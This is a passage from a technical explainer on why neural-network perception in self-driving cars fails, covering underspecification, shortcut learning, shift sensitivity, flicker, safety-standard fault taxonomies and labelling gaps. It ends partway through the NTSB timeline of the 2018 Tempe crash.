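On ordinary ImageNet test images, the copies performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The team then tested them on artificially degraded versions of the same images, at the strongest setting. On coarsely pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on degraded ones. On brightened images, the copies differed very little, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

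The team repeated the test with a larger network that had first trained on 300 million images. Its accuracy on pixelated images was much higher, at 55.5 per cent, and the difference between its copies was smaller, at 0.8 points. But on images with reduced contrast the copies differed by 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images. More data and a larger network had improved average accuracy but had not made the outcome of a training run predictable.

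Another of their experiments tested a change of camera, which car manufacturers also face. They trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' accuracy varied more on a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two copies whose confidence was about equally reliable on the four familiar camera types differed markedly in that reliability on the new one. A developer who had tested only with the familiar cameras would have had no basis for choosing between them.

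None of this work was about driving, and the strongest image degradations are harsher than most weather. But Abrecht and colleagues name underspecification as a concern for driving perception too, since two networks with the same loss can have entirely different, unexpected weaknesses. Test results for one trained network therefore may not hold for another, even if only the random seed differs.

### Shortcuts

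Some of the equally good solutions rely on a feature that the developers never meant the network to use. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails under different conditions. In their example, the training pictures always showed stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but when the shapes appeared in other positions, it did no better than guessing. It had learned to classify the pictures by position, which worked as well as shape in the training data.

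Geirhos and colleagues report that image classifiers recognised cows in photographs taken on grass but failed on cows at a beach, and that one system described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. If nearly every labelled pedestrian in a driving dataset stands on a pavement, a network could similarly learn to rely on the pavement to detect pedestrians and miss those in the road.

Training can make a detector rely more on the background than on an object's outline. In a simple example, a detector computes the score $z = as + bc$, where $s$ is +1 for a human outline and −1 for any other, and $c$ is +2 for an object on the pavement and −2 for one on the carriageway. In the training data, every person is on the pavement and every other object is on the carriageway, so any weights with $a + 2b = 4$ give people a score of 4, or 98 per cent confidence. The intended solution is $a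 = 4$ and $b = 0$. But if both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises $b$ twice as fast as $a$, because the background signal is twice as strong. When the score for people reaches 4, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 1.6$. A person on the carriageway then gets a score of 0.8 − 3.2 = −2.4, or 8 per cent confidence, and the detector discards them.

Here the training data are consistent with the right solution, but also with wrong ones. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where using the wrong feature improves performance on the training data. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink with which doctors had marked suspicious spots. The ink carried information that was absent from the skin itself, so a network that ignored it would have scored worse. Something similar could happen in driving data if people label pedestrians who were visible a moment earlier but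 are completely hidden in the current frame. The surroundings are then the only clue, and using them lowers the loss. Training with another random seed may happen to fix the first problem, but the second requires different data or labels.

The shortcuts a network can learn also depend on its architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the positions of the stars and moons in this way, because it applies the same units at every position of the image.

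### Small shifts and pasted objects

Between 2018 and 2022, several groups measured how much a network's output changes when the image changes slightly. Developers have since replaced most of those networks, so the measured rates are out of date, but the causes the groups identified are still relevant.

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six classifiers on 1,000 random ImageNet photos, making one-pixel changes that people could not see. They shifted each photo's crop, moved a shrunken copy across a black background or a filled-in one, or enlarged the copy. In the worst cases, a classifier's top answer changed for nearly 30 per cent of the photos. Shifting the crop, which is closest to what happens when a camera turns, changed between 5 and 14 per cent of the answers.

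A small shift of the image can change a convolutional network's output, even though the network applies the same units everywhere. Azulay and Weiss trace this partly to layers that keep their results only at every second position to save computation. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when a wheel is exactly at its centre and 0 otherwise, and the layer keeps only the even positions. The layer's total response is then 1 for a wheel at position 10 and 0 for a wheel at position 11. In one of the networks, such layers together kept only every 60th position in each direction, so the response was guaranteed to stay the same for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. The second cause is the training data. Training on randomly shifted crops teaches a network to ignore shifts, but mainly in images that resemble typical training photos.

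In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tested object detectors by cutting an object out of one photo, pasting it into another and moving it around. When they pasted an elephant into a living room, the detector missed it in some positions, labelled it a chair in another, and at times no longer detected a cup or a book elsewhere in the room. Across 29 images, the boxes around the original objects changed substantially at 20.6 per cent of the positions, meaning that their average overlap with the earlier boxes fell below a half. Much of this effect came from the pasted object covering others. The figure fell to 6.7 per cent when they excluded positions where the pasted object hid more than a fifth of any object's box, and to 4.5 per cent when they excluded positions with any overlap.

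The cut edges also look unnatural, and elephants rarely appear in living rooms, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a street scene would cause such errors. A smaller test in the same paper gives better evidence of the cause. A detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra, and still did so after Rosenfeld and colleagues blacked out everything outside its bounding box. When they also blacked out the background inside the box, the label changed to "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random values, it changed to "dog". The label therefore depended on pixels that showed no part of the cat.

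### Flicker from frame to frame

As a car moves, its camera image changes slightly from frame to frame, and its detector processes each frame separately. The detector may find a person in one frame and miss them in the next, which engineers call flicker. *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras* (2018) compared the detector YOLO with human counts on 180 images from three street cameras, taken one second apart. One person was in view at a street café for 12 seconds, during which YOLO variously detected zero, one or two people.

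A detector's output can vary from frame to frame even when nothing in the scene moves. For *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022), researchers pointed a camera at a static scene, took the frames without video compression and removed the flicker of fluorescent lamps. The detectors' counts became steadier but still varied noticeably, presumably because of sensor noise and small adjustments by the camera itself. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Thiruvathukal, 2022) measured a consistency between frames of 83.2 to 97.1 per cent on videos made for testing trackers, depending on the video collection. *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives* (2019) compared several detector designs and found that average accuracy was a poor guide to steadiness.

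A tracker can bridge some of these gaps. If a detector misses a person in one frame in ten and the misses are independent, the chance of missing three given frames in a row is one in a thousand. But if the cause lasts, such as a shadow that stays on the person for a second, three misses in a row are nearly as common as one. The tracker therefore needs a limit on how long it keeps an object that the detector no longer reports. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, keeps an object that was recently detected with high confidence for at most two missed detector runs. In trials, keeping it for five or eight lowered accuracy because boxes remained where there was no longer an object. At ten detector runs a second, two runs last 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. Abrecht and colleagues list such instability among the safety concerns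 for driving because every component after the detector has to handle it.

### How newer networks compare

Larger networks have reduced some of these errors. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) repeated the one-pixel test with crops that imitate a slight turn of the camera. A random one-pixel shift changed the predicted class for 5.5 per cent of images with the older ResNet-50, 2.4 per cent with DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images, and 5.6 per cent with OpenCLIP, which was trained on two billion captioned images. The size and variety of the training data alone therefore do not explain DINOv2's improvement.

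They also examined the features that a classifier, or a detector built on the same network, uses to compute its answer. For each image, they found the most similar one among 1,300 images of the same class, then shifted the image by one pixel and searched again. With DINOv2, at least one of the possible shifts changed the nearest neighbour for about 38 per cent of the images. This is a strict test, since a tiny change can swap two neighbours that are almost equally similar. Still, the result suggests that some changes in the features don't show up in the class label.

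Changing the architecture helps more directly. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) redesigns an image classifier so that its layers no longer lose information when they reduce the resolution. Random shifts left the predicted class unchanged for 99.5 per cent of the images, compared with 91.4 per cent for the original design, and accuracy stayed at about 82 per cent. The redesigned network also handled half-pixel shifts, which matter because objects on a road do not move in whole pixels. In this test, however, pixels that left one side of the image re-entered on the other. With a real camera, new scenery enters instead, and Shifman and Weiss showed that an earlier network with perfect scores on wrap-around shifts was still vulnerable to shifts that bring in new scenery.

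For larger changes, *CNS-Bench* (2025) measures accuracy as an image condition gradually strengthens. At the strongest level, ConvNeXt-Large, a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet, had dropped from 93 to 80 per cent. A large version of CLIP, a vision-language model trained on captioned images, started lower at 87 per cent but ended higher at 82. A CLIP model built on the old ResNet-50 design dropped from 81 to 67 per cent, which is further evidence that training on captions does not by itself explain the large CLIP model's smaller drop.

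These newer tests all used general photo collections and classifiers, so they do not give error rates for a driving detector. For road scenes, the 2025 fog experiments by Schmidt and colleagues are consistent with the older work. In 2026, Pavlitska and colleagues still list poor generalisation and poor robustness among the main limitations of driving perception, but their paper is a risk analysis with no new measurements.

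### Why training usually finds a smooth function

Networks are usually right on new images, but they would be useless there if training picked at random among all functions that fit the data. Something therefore steers training towards functions more like $f$ than like $h$, possibly a preference for small weights. Engineers often add a small penalty on weight size to the loss, and gradient descent may favour small weights even without it.

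Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, worked out what this preference implies for networks with one input, one output and a single layer of ReLU units. He describes the networks that fit the data exactly with the smallest weights, not counting the constants and one straight-line term. The weight penalty for a function equals the total change in its slope. The slope of $f$ never changes, so its penalty is 0. The slope of $g$ changes once, from −1 to 2, for a penalty of 3. The slope of $h$ goes from −1 to 7, then to −9 and back to −1, for a penalty of 8 + 16 + 8 = 32. If the target outputs at the four training points are 2, 1, −1 and −2, the points lie on one straight line, and by Hanin's theorem $f$ is the only smallest-weight solution.

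His result also limits the error between data points. If the true function has a slope of at most $L$ and there are $m$ evenly spaced examples between 0 and 1, every smallest-weight network is within $2L/m$ of the true function. With a slope of 7 and 100 examples, the error is at most 0.14. But the guarantee requires examples close together everywhere. Placing them 0.01 apart takes about 100 examples for one input but about $10^{20}$ for a grid over ten inputs, and an image has millions of inputs.

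Hanin does not prove that training reaches the smallest weights. He calls it plausible but far from obvious, and the question is even harder for deep networks. In the experiments with shifted images, most one-pixel shifts leave the answer unchanged, so the functions are smooth in most places, but spikes like the one in $h$ do occur.

A smooth function can also be the wrong one. Suppose the object at $x = 4.25$ is a person crouching beside a parked car, and the person's outline resembles a post more than a standing adult. Then $h$ is right and $f$ misses the person, with 78 per cent confidence that nobody is there. The preference for small weights would lead to this error, because none of the four training points requires a spike. One labelled example of a crouching person at 4.25 would rule out $f$, but somebody first has to notice that the training data lacks one.

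## How data-driven failures differ from hardware faults and programming faults

The function $f$ misses the person crouching at $x = 4.25$ because of what the network learned or did not learn from its data, so the miss is a data-driven failure. The computer evaluates $3 - x$ correctly, and the code does what its programmer intended. A random hardware fault, such as a memory bit that flips at an unpredictable moment, could make the detector miss the same person. A programming fault, which is a mistake that makes code depart from its specification, could too. The planner would receive the same incomplete list in all three cases, but engineers need different methods to prevent, detect and repair each kind of failure.

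### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who build dependable computers describe failures as the result of a chain from fault to error to failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard form of this chain. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) follows it, defining a fault as the presumed cause of an error, and an error as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the error reaches the system's output and alters the service the system delivers.

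A flipped bit in one of the detector's weights is a fault. When a unit multiplies an input by that weight, it gets a wrong sum, which is an error. If the correct and wrong sums are both negative, the ReLU turns both into zero and the error disappears. If the error instead spreads through the later layers and a pedestrian is missing from the output, the detector has failed. According to Laprie's slides *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, a failure in one component can cause a fault in the next. Here, the detector's failure gives the planner a faulty input, and the car as a whole fails only if it doesn't brake.

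*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that terms such as "error" and "fault" have no consistent meaning across standards. It adopts definitions in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the resulting defect in the software, so the error comes before the fault. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct value" (quoted in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023). Under this definition, missing a crouching pedestrian is an error even if nobody specified that the detector should find people who crouch.

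### One missed stop sign under three standards

ISO 26262 distinguishes two kinds of failure that could explain why a car does not brake for a stop sign. A random hardware failure occurs unpredictably during a part's lifetime and follows a probability distribution. For example, radiation may flip a bit in the memory that holds the network's weights. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. For example, a programmer might have written code that deletes every bounding box touching the right-hand edge of the frame, where the sign is. The *White Paper* quotes both definitions and adds that the standard addresses both kinds of failure for hardware but only systematic failures for software.

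Now suppose that the memory and the code are fine, but stickers cover part of the sign and the sun is low. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this case under "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain that the standard starts from a functional insufficiency, in either the specification or the performance. The specification is insufficient if the engineers chose too short a detection range for the roads in the ODD, and the performance is insufficient if the detector misses too many objects within its range. Either insufficiency can remain hidden until a triggering condition, here the stickers and the low sun, produces a wrong output. The car then fails to brake, which is the hazardous behaviour. This becomes a hazardous event if a lorry is crossing the junction, although the lorry's driver may still brake in time to prevent harm.

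A single wrong output seldom creates a hazard, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe hazards as patterns of errors over time, such as the total time for which the detector misses an obstacle during an approach. With the braking figures used earlier, the car needs 23 metres to stop. If the sign becomes visible at 60 metres, the car can travel 37 metres, or about 2.7 seconds, before it has to detect the sign. At ten frames a second, the detector can miss the sign for 26 frames and the car still stops in time, but if it misses the sign for 30 frames, the car crosses the line.

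The third account traces the insufficiency to its source. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems, extends ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies, and adds a causal model for this tracing. A gap in data coverage can begin as a gap in the specification. For the stickered sign, the written description of road signs might have omitted damage, so the recording team had no reason to look for damaged signs, and the network learned a rule that works only when the whole red surface is visible. The certification company UL gives a similar example, in which an insufficient specification leaves a kind of animal out of the training data, and the network later fails to detect that animal on the road.

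The published scope of ISO/PAS 8800 lists three sources of unsafe behaviour in AI elements: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Hawkins (2025) makes the same distinction in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. His worked example of a stop-sign detector covers only functional insufficiencies and leaves hardware failures and computing-platform faults to other analyses. A diagram by Burton and Herd, which Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *What's Really Different with AI?*, separates three places to look for these insufficiencies: the definition of the task and its inputs, the data, and the trained model. ISO/PAS 8800 is still new, but ISO already lists it as due for revision.

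### Fourteen sources of insufficiency

Abrecht and colleagues give a more detailed list of what can make a perception network insufficient. They call each source a safety concern and sort fourteen of them into four groups:

- Open-world context: nobody can specify the ODD in full detail, the data cover it insufficiently, and the distribution shifts over time.
- Data preparation: information leaks between training and test sets, labels are poor, the data are biased, or they come from a different domain than the one in which the car drives.
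- Network characteristics: choices made while building the model have side effects, its uncertainty is hard to quantify, its outputs are brittle, and people cannot understand how it reaches them.
- Analysis and evaluation: intention, specification and implementation do not match, the performance measures ignore safety, and nobody knows what the network will output in rare cases.

Most of the open-world and data-preparation concerns describe specification gaps, coverage gaps, or ways in which they arise. Leakage and unsuitable performance measures instead hide gaps that already exist. Brittleness fits neither description well, since a network can be wrong very close to a well-covered example. The list grew out of discussions among safety experts and doesn't include data on how often each concern leads to a failure on the road.

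Classifying failures by source is useful because identical wrong outputs can need different remedies. A detector may miss a stop sign because an attacker has stuck a patch on it, which exploits brittleness, or because the training data lacked the sign's design. Training on attacked images may help with the patch but does little for the new design. Abrecht and colleagues also point out that some wrong outputs do no harm. The car still stops, for example, if the network mistakes the new sign for another sign that requires stopping.

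### The three kinds of failure compared

The table compares typical cases.

| | Random hardware fault | Programming fault | Data-driven failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | physical defect, such as wear or radiation damage | human mistake in design or code | gap in specification or data, or a brittle learned function |
| Repeatability | unpredictable timing; may vanish after a restart | same input and internal state give the same result | same frame gives the same output, but the next frame may not |
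| Failure rate | can be estimated per hour of operation | usually none given | can be measured, but only for a stated mix of conditions |
| Locating the cause | usually possible, down to a component | usually possible, down to lines of code | rarely possible, down to particular weights or images |
| Effect of a duplicate unit | large, if the units fail independently | none, if both run the same code on the same input | none, if both run the same network on the same input |
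| Effect of a repair | restores the original behaviour | removes the mistake from every car | may remove the failure but also change other outputs |

A data-driven failure can usually be reproduced, although it can look random on the road, as the flicker described earlier does. If a detector misses a sign, it normally misses it again when an engineer replays the same frame on the same computer. A restart therefore does not help, whereas it may clear a flipped bit.

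IADC's *Random Failure*, a glossary entry from the drilling industry, reproduces a definition from ISO/TR 12489 under which a systematic failure occurs with probability 1 once certain conditions hold. The uncertainty lies in how often those conditions occur. According to Model Engineering Solutions' *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods*, an analysis under ISO 26262 does not cover the probability of systematic failures.

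Engineers also need a failure rate for a learned component. Hawkins's example starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which a designer can convert into a probability for each sign. But the actual miss rate can depend on where the car drives. If a detector misses only signs with heavy stickers, and the car passes 30 stop signs an hour, it misses 0.006 signs an hour where one sign in 5,000 has such stickers. In a district where one in 50 has them, the same detector misses 0.6 an hour, a hundred times as many. A hardware failure rate also depends on conditions such as temperature, but manufacturers can list most of these and reproduce them in a test chamber, while nobody has a comparable list of everything that affects a camera image.

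### Why a second copy does not help

Aircraft and car makers often protect a critical function by computing it twice. Suppose a computer fails at random with a probability of $10^{-5}$ per hour, which is about once in 11 years of continuous operation. If two such computers fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10},$$

or about once in 1.1 million years.

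Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. ISO 26262, as quoted in Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, uses the term "dependent failures" for those whose joint probability is not the simple product of the individual probabilities. One type is the common-cause failure. If only 1 per cent of the failures come from something both computers share, such as a power supply, the probability of losing both in one hour rises to about $10^{-7}$, a thousand times the figure for independent units.

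Two copies of one network share the same learned function, so running both does not protect against errors in that function. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 for long enough to matter. If two detectors made such misses independently, both would miss the same person in one case in a million. But if two computers run the same weights on the same frames, they miss the same people, and the rate stays at one in 1,000. A circuit that compares their outputs can reveal a flipped bit in one computer, but it raises no alarm when both miss the same person, because their outputs agree. Giving each copy its own camera helps when a failure depends on tiny differences between images, but not when the person's posture is missing from the training data.

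Training the two networks with different random seeds helps somewhat more. As D'Amour and colleagues showed, such networks can have similar scores and different weaknesses. But some people are hard for both networks to detect. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 is a hard case and each network misses half of the hard cases, plus one in 2,000 of everyone else. Each network then misses about one person in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both networks miss the same person in about

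$$0.001 \times 0.5^2 + 0.999 \times 0.0005^2 \approx 0.00025$$

of cases, or one in 4,000. This is four times better than a single network, but 250 times worse than a designer would calculate by simply squaring the overall rate. Sensors that work on different physical principles can reduce the overlap further, as the section on remedies explains.

Similarly, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) concludes that some classes of pedestrian detector error, such as missed detections, may have no effective countermeasure while the car is driving. The designers then have to do more to prevent those errors before release.

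### Borderline cases

A flipped bit in a weight is a random hardware fault, although the result can look like something the network learned. In the common 32-bit number format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by 0.00000006, which is harmless. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Flipping other bits has intermediate effects and may make the detector keep missing only certain signs until the computer reloads its weights. A checksum, a short number computed from the stored weights, can reveal the change without any test image. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) makes the same distinction for a unit whose connections change at random during operation. It says this only appears to be a machine-learning fault, because the defect is in the platform that runs the network.

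**Swapped colour channels** are a programming fault. Suppose the camera software delivers colour values in the order blue, green, red, but the network expects red, green, blue. A stop sign with the red, green and blue values (200, 30, 30) then reaches the network as (30, 30, 200), which is a blue sign. The weights are intact, and a test for unfamiliar inputs might flag the image because it is far from the training data. But the right remedy is to change one line of code, which corrects every frame, rather than to add training data. If the same swap had occurred during training, the network would have learned with blue stop signs, and the swap would cause no failure.

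Failures caused by wrong labels are harder to classify. A person who labels a stop sign as an advertisement makes a mistake much like a programmer's, and may even break a written labelling rule. If the network misses a stop sign as a result, the failure is still data-driven in the terminology used here, because the hardware and the code work as designed. The effects also differ from those of a coding mistake. One wrong label among thousands of correct ones may have no visible effect, and Abrecht and colleagues mention that a small amount of label noise can even help a network generalise. A consistently wrong labelling rule is more dangerous, because the network learns the error and its wrong answers match the wrong labels in the test set.

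A missed detection caused by rounding on the vehicle's chip can be either a functional insufficiency or the result of a programming fault. Engineers often store weights with 8 bits instead of 32 to save time and energy. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the possible values are about 0.008 apart. For a unit with 100 inputs of size 1, the rounding errors typically add up to about 0.02. That is enough to turn a raw score of +0.01 negative, which discards the box if the threshold is 0.5. If the chip rounds as its documentation describes, the miss is a functional insufficiency that a design choice exposed. If the rounding code doesn't follow the documentation, it has a programming fault. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify differences between the development computer and the target hardware and to evaluate their effect on safety. Running the same images on both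 would reveal the problem in either case.

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 overlap when sensors age. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns hardware degradation mainly to ISO 26262 and environmental effects, such as dirt on a sensor cover, to ISO 21448. But it concludes that a camera or other sensor that loses its calibration through ageing may fall under either, depending on the safety analysis. Some cases combine degradation with environmental effects, as when moisture enters a cracked lens and condenses. A written tolerance for lens cloudiness would settle many of these cases. The hardware is faulty if the lens is cloudier than the tolerance allows, and the detector is insufficient if it still misses people when the lens is within tolerance.

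A detector can miss a **vehicle type that goes on sale after release** even if the detector has no defect and perhaps nobody made a mistake. The training data may have covered every vehicle on the road at the time. When a delivery vehicle with an unusual shape appears two years later, every car with the same detector may fail to recognise it from the first day. Because changes on the road can open coverage gaps after release, ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to keep monitoring their cars in operation, and a manufacturer that ignored reports of such misses would be making a mistake.

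### A new kind of failure or an ordinary systematic one

Some engineers think learned errors differ fundamentally from conventional ones. The trade publication All About Industries compares a software error to a broken gear, which a mechanic can find and replace, and an insufficiency in an AI system to a map with a missing road, where the map is incomplete but not defective. ISO 26262 deals with risks that arise when a system departs from its specified behaviour, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider its coverage of insufficiencies in AI components inadequate. When a detector misses a crouching person, an engineer cannot show that it departed from its specification if nobody specified how a crouching person looks.

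There is also a good case for treating learned errors as ordinary systematic faults. They meet the ISO 26262 definition because the same image leads to the same wrong output until someone changes the data, the training or the design. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* accepts that faults in a training set or learning algorithm are specific to machine learning. However, it argues that they have the same effect as most software faults, an incorrect output for some input, so the standard's existing recommendations for analysing failures apply. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) found that its statistical methods largely apply to both learned and conventional components, with extra care for problems such as overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely.

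Nolte and colleagues argue that research and standards separate "AI-related" problems from others too strictly. In their example, a car drives past a row of parked vehicles too fast to stop for a pedestrian hidden between them. Nobody had specified that hidden areas can contain people, so a program of hand-written rules would have the same gap. They therefore recommend analysing dangerous behaviour without regard to the technology, and only then looking for causes in hardware, sensors or learned components. They still regard some problems as specific to AI, including the choice of class labels, the coverage of the dataset and the difficulty of explaining a network's output. Their position paper uses a hypothetical case, so it does not show that the shared analysis would find more hazards.

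The work of Pavlitska and colleagues suggests that at least the first step, hazard analysis, can be shared across all three kinds of failure. According to their survey of standards, ISO 26262 covers none of the five network limitations they examine. They could still use its hazard analysis, which rates severity, exposure and whether a driver could prevent the harm, because it depends only on how the car behaves. A missed pedestrian is equally dangerous whatever caused the miss.

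On the definitions alone, the case for calling learned errors systematic is stronger. But many methods for dealing with systematic faults require people to read the program and compare it with a specification. A reviewer can find the line of code that deletes boxes at the edge of the frame, but no single line or weight contains the rule that crouching people are posts. Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that tests have executed, often guides testing, but it is less useful for a neural network. A single picture of an empty road makes a typical detector carry out nearly all its multiplications, so coverage can approach 100 per cent before the detector has processed an image of a pedestrian.

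## Why the perception task is hard to specify

Nobody has a complete specification for a pedestrian detector on real streets, so a reviewer cannot fully check the detector against one. Such a specification would have to define the correct boxes for every possible camera frame. "Put a box around every pedestrian" is incomplete because it does not define which pixel values amount to a pedestrian. As Abrecht and colleagues point out, the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite, so every written description has to stop at a coarser level, such as the lanes, traffic lights and road users at a junction. Below that level, the labels, the loss and the choice of data determine what the network does.

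### Intended, specified and implemented behaviour

Abrecht and colleagues use a scheme by Stellet and colleagues with three circles: the behaviour people want from a system, the behaviour they specified, and the behaviour the finished system shows. The circles overlap only partly, which gives six kinds of mismatch. In the table, "specified" means that the labels contain a box, and the test labels follow the same rules as the training labels.

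| Case | Intended | Specified | Implemented | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person lying on the road, omitted from the labelling guide | yes | no | no | correct |
| Person in a carnival costume, omitted from the guide | yes | no | yes | false positive |
| Wheelchair user, labelled but rare in training | yes | yes | no | false negative |
| Person on a poster, under the rule "label every human figure" | no | yes | yes | correct |
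| Reflection in a shop window, under the same rule | no | yes | no | false negative |
| Shadow of a post | no | no | yes | false positive |

The test gives the right result only for the wheelchair user and the shadow. It counts the person in costume as a phantom, so a developer who retrains the network to remove such "errors" would teach it to ignore people in costume. The person lying on the road and the poster are worse cases, because the labels and the output agree and the test shows no error. More test images labelled under the same guide would not reveal either case, so somebody has to compare the guide with what people want.

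### Decisions that act as a specification

The list of classes is the first of these decisions. A detector with the classes "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle" has to assign any other object to one of them or ignore it.

Rules in the labelling guide also become requirements for the detector, even if they were written only to save labelling time. Suppose the guide allows labellers to skip people less than 25 pixels high, and the camera has a wide-angle lens with a focal length of 500 pixels. An adult 1.7 metres tall falls below 25 pixels beyond 34 metres, but a child 1.1 metres tall does so beyond 22 metres. The vehicle described earlier needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h. A detector can therefore satisfy the guide and still detect some children too late for the vehicle to stop in time.

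Loss weights express how bad one error is compared with another. Abrecht and colleagues note, for example, that mistaking a person for road is more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. Suppose engineers multiply the loss on real pedestrians by $w$. For an outline that is a pedestrian with probability $p$, the confidence that minimises the average loss is then

$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}.$$

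With $w = 10$ and a threshold of 0.5, the detector should report an outline whenever $p$ exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The weight in the training script thus amounts to a safety requirement. But Abrecht and colleagues add that engineers sometimes have to adapt a loss to make training converge. Someone who later reads the script cannot tell whether the 10 was chosen because of a judgement about risk or to make training converge.

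The choice of data settles most of what the written specification leaves open. A team uses the ODD to decide where and when to record, and Abrecht and colleagues rely on varied real-world recordings to supply the fine detail that nobody specified. Those recordings also reflect how often different people appear on the street, so they contain far fewer wheelchair users than people walking. Even with perfect labels and weights, several different networks could fit the recordings equally well, as D'Amour and colleagues showed.

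### What "pedestrian" should cover

A planner uses the class "pedestrian" to infer that someone is at this position, moves at walking pace, would be badly injured in a collision, and follows the rules for people on foot. In the hard cases, only some of these inferences hold.

A wheelchair user needs at least the same protection as someone walking, so most guides would sensibly include them. A seated person is perhaps 1.3 metres high. With the focal length of 2,000 pixels used earlier, they appear 130 pixels high at 20 metres, and software that assumes a height of 1.7 metres estimates their distance as 26 metres. Including them in the class therefore creates a new requirement for the distance estimate.

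A person pushing a bicycle is walking, but the bicycle makes up much of their outline. A labeling guide could label them as a pedestrian, a cyclist, or a pedestrian and a separate bicycle. If the label is "cyclist", the planner may predict that they will ride along the lane when they are walking across it.

Labelling a reflection in a shop window as a pedestrian is wrong because nobody is behind the glass, but the reflection may show a real person hidden behind a parked van. Instructing labellers to ignore reflections discards that warning, while instructing them to label reflections as pedestrians puts the person in the wrong place.

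A life-size cardboard figure can produce the same camera frame as a person standing still, so no function of that frame alone can be right in both cases, whatever the guide requires. The specification has to either allow more input, such as laser distances or a few seconds of video, or permit the car to brake for some cardboard figures.

A detector can draw the right box around a police officer directing traffic and assign the right class, but still not report the officer's hand signals, which override the traffic light. The detector meets its specification, but the specification has no output for gestures. Manual traffic control was also the subject of a recall in 2026.

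### Errors in the labels

Even where the guide is clear, labellers do not always follow it. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) reports that labelling companies often delivered wrong labels to a large centre for autonomous-vehicle development, which can lead to safety risks in the trained networks. The paper's system, Fixx, uses existing labels and models to learn how the features of labelled objects are usually distributed, then ranks the labels that fit badly, such as a "pedestrian" five metres long. On real datasets, the share of flagged labels that were wrong was up to twice as high as with earlier methods.

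That figure measures how efficiently a reviewer can search, not the share of wrong labels in driving data. A method that learns from existing labels is also unlikely to detect a mistake that all of them share. If every labeller omits people lying down, for example, the omission looks normal. Abrecht and colleagues (2024) still call perfect labelling an elusive goal, partly because labels depend on specifications written by people.

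Wrong labels in a test set can make a detector look worse or better than it is. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 labelled pedestrians and another 100 that the labellers missed. The detector finds 9,950 of the labelled pedestrians and reports 50 where there are none.

- If it also finds all 100 overlooked people, the test counts them as phantoms and reports 150 instead of 50. A developer might raise the confidence threshold in response and lose real pedestrians.
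- If it finds none of them, perhaps because they are as hard to see for the network as for the labellers, the test reports a miss rate of 0.5 per cent. The true rate is 150 in 10,100, or 1.5 per cent.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) makes it possible to follow the software's view of her almost second by second. The sensors did not overlook her. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. At 71 km/h, the vehicle needed about 28 metres to stop at 7 m/s², the hardest braking its software allowed. The following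 entries come from the NTSB's timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | alternately along that lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
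| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the vehicle's way |
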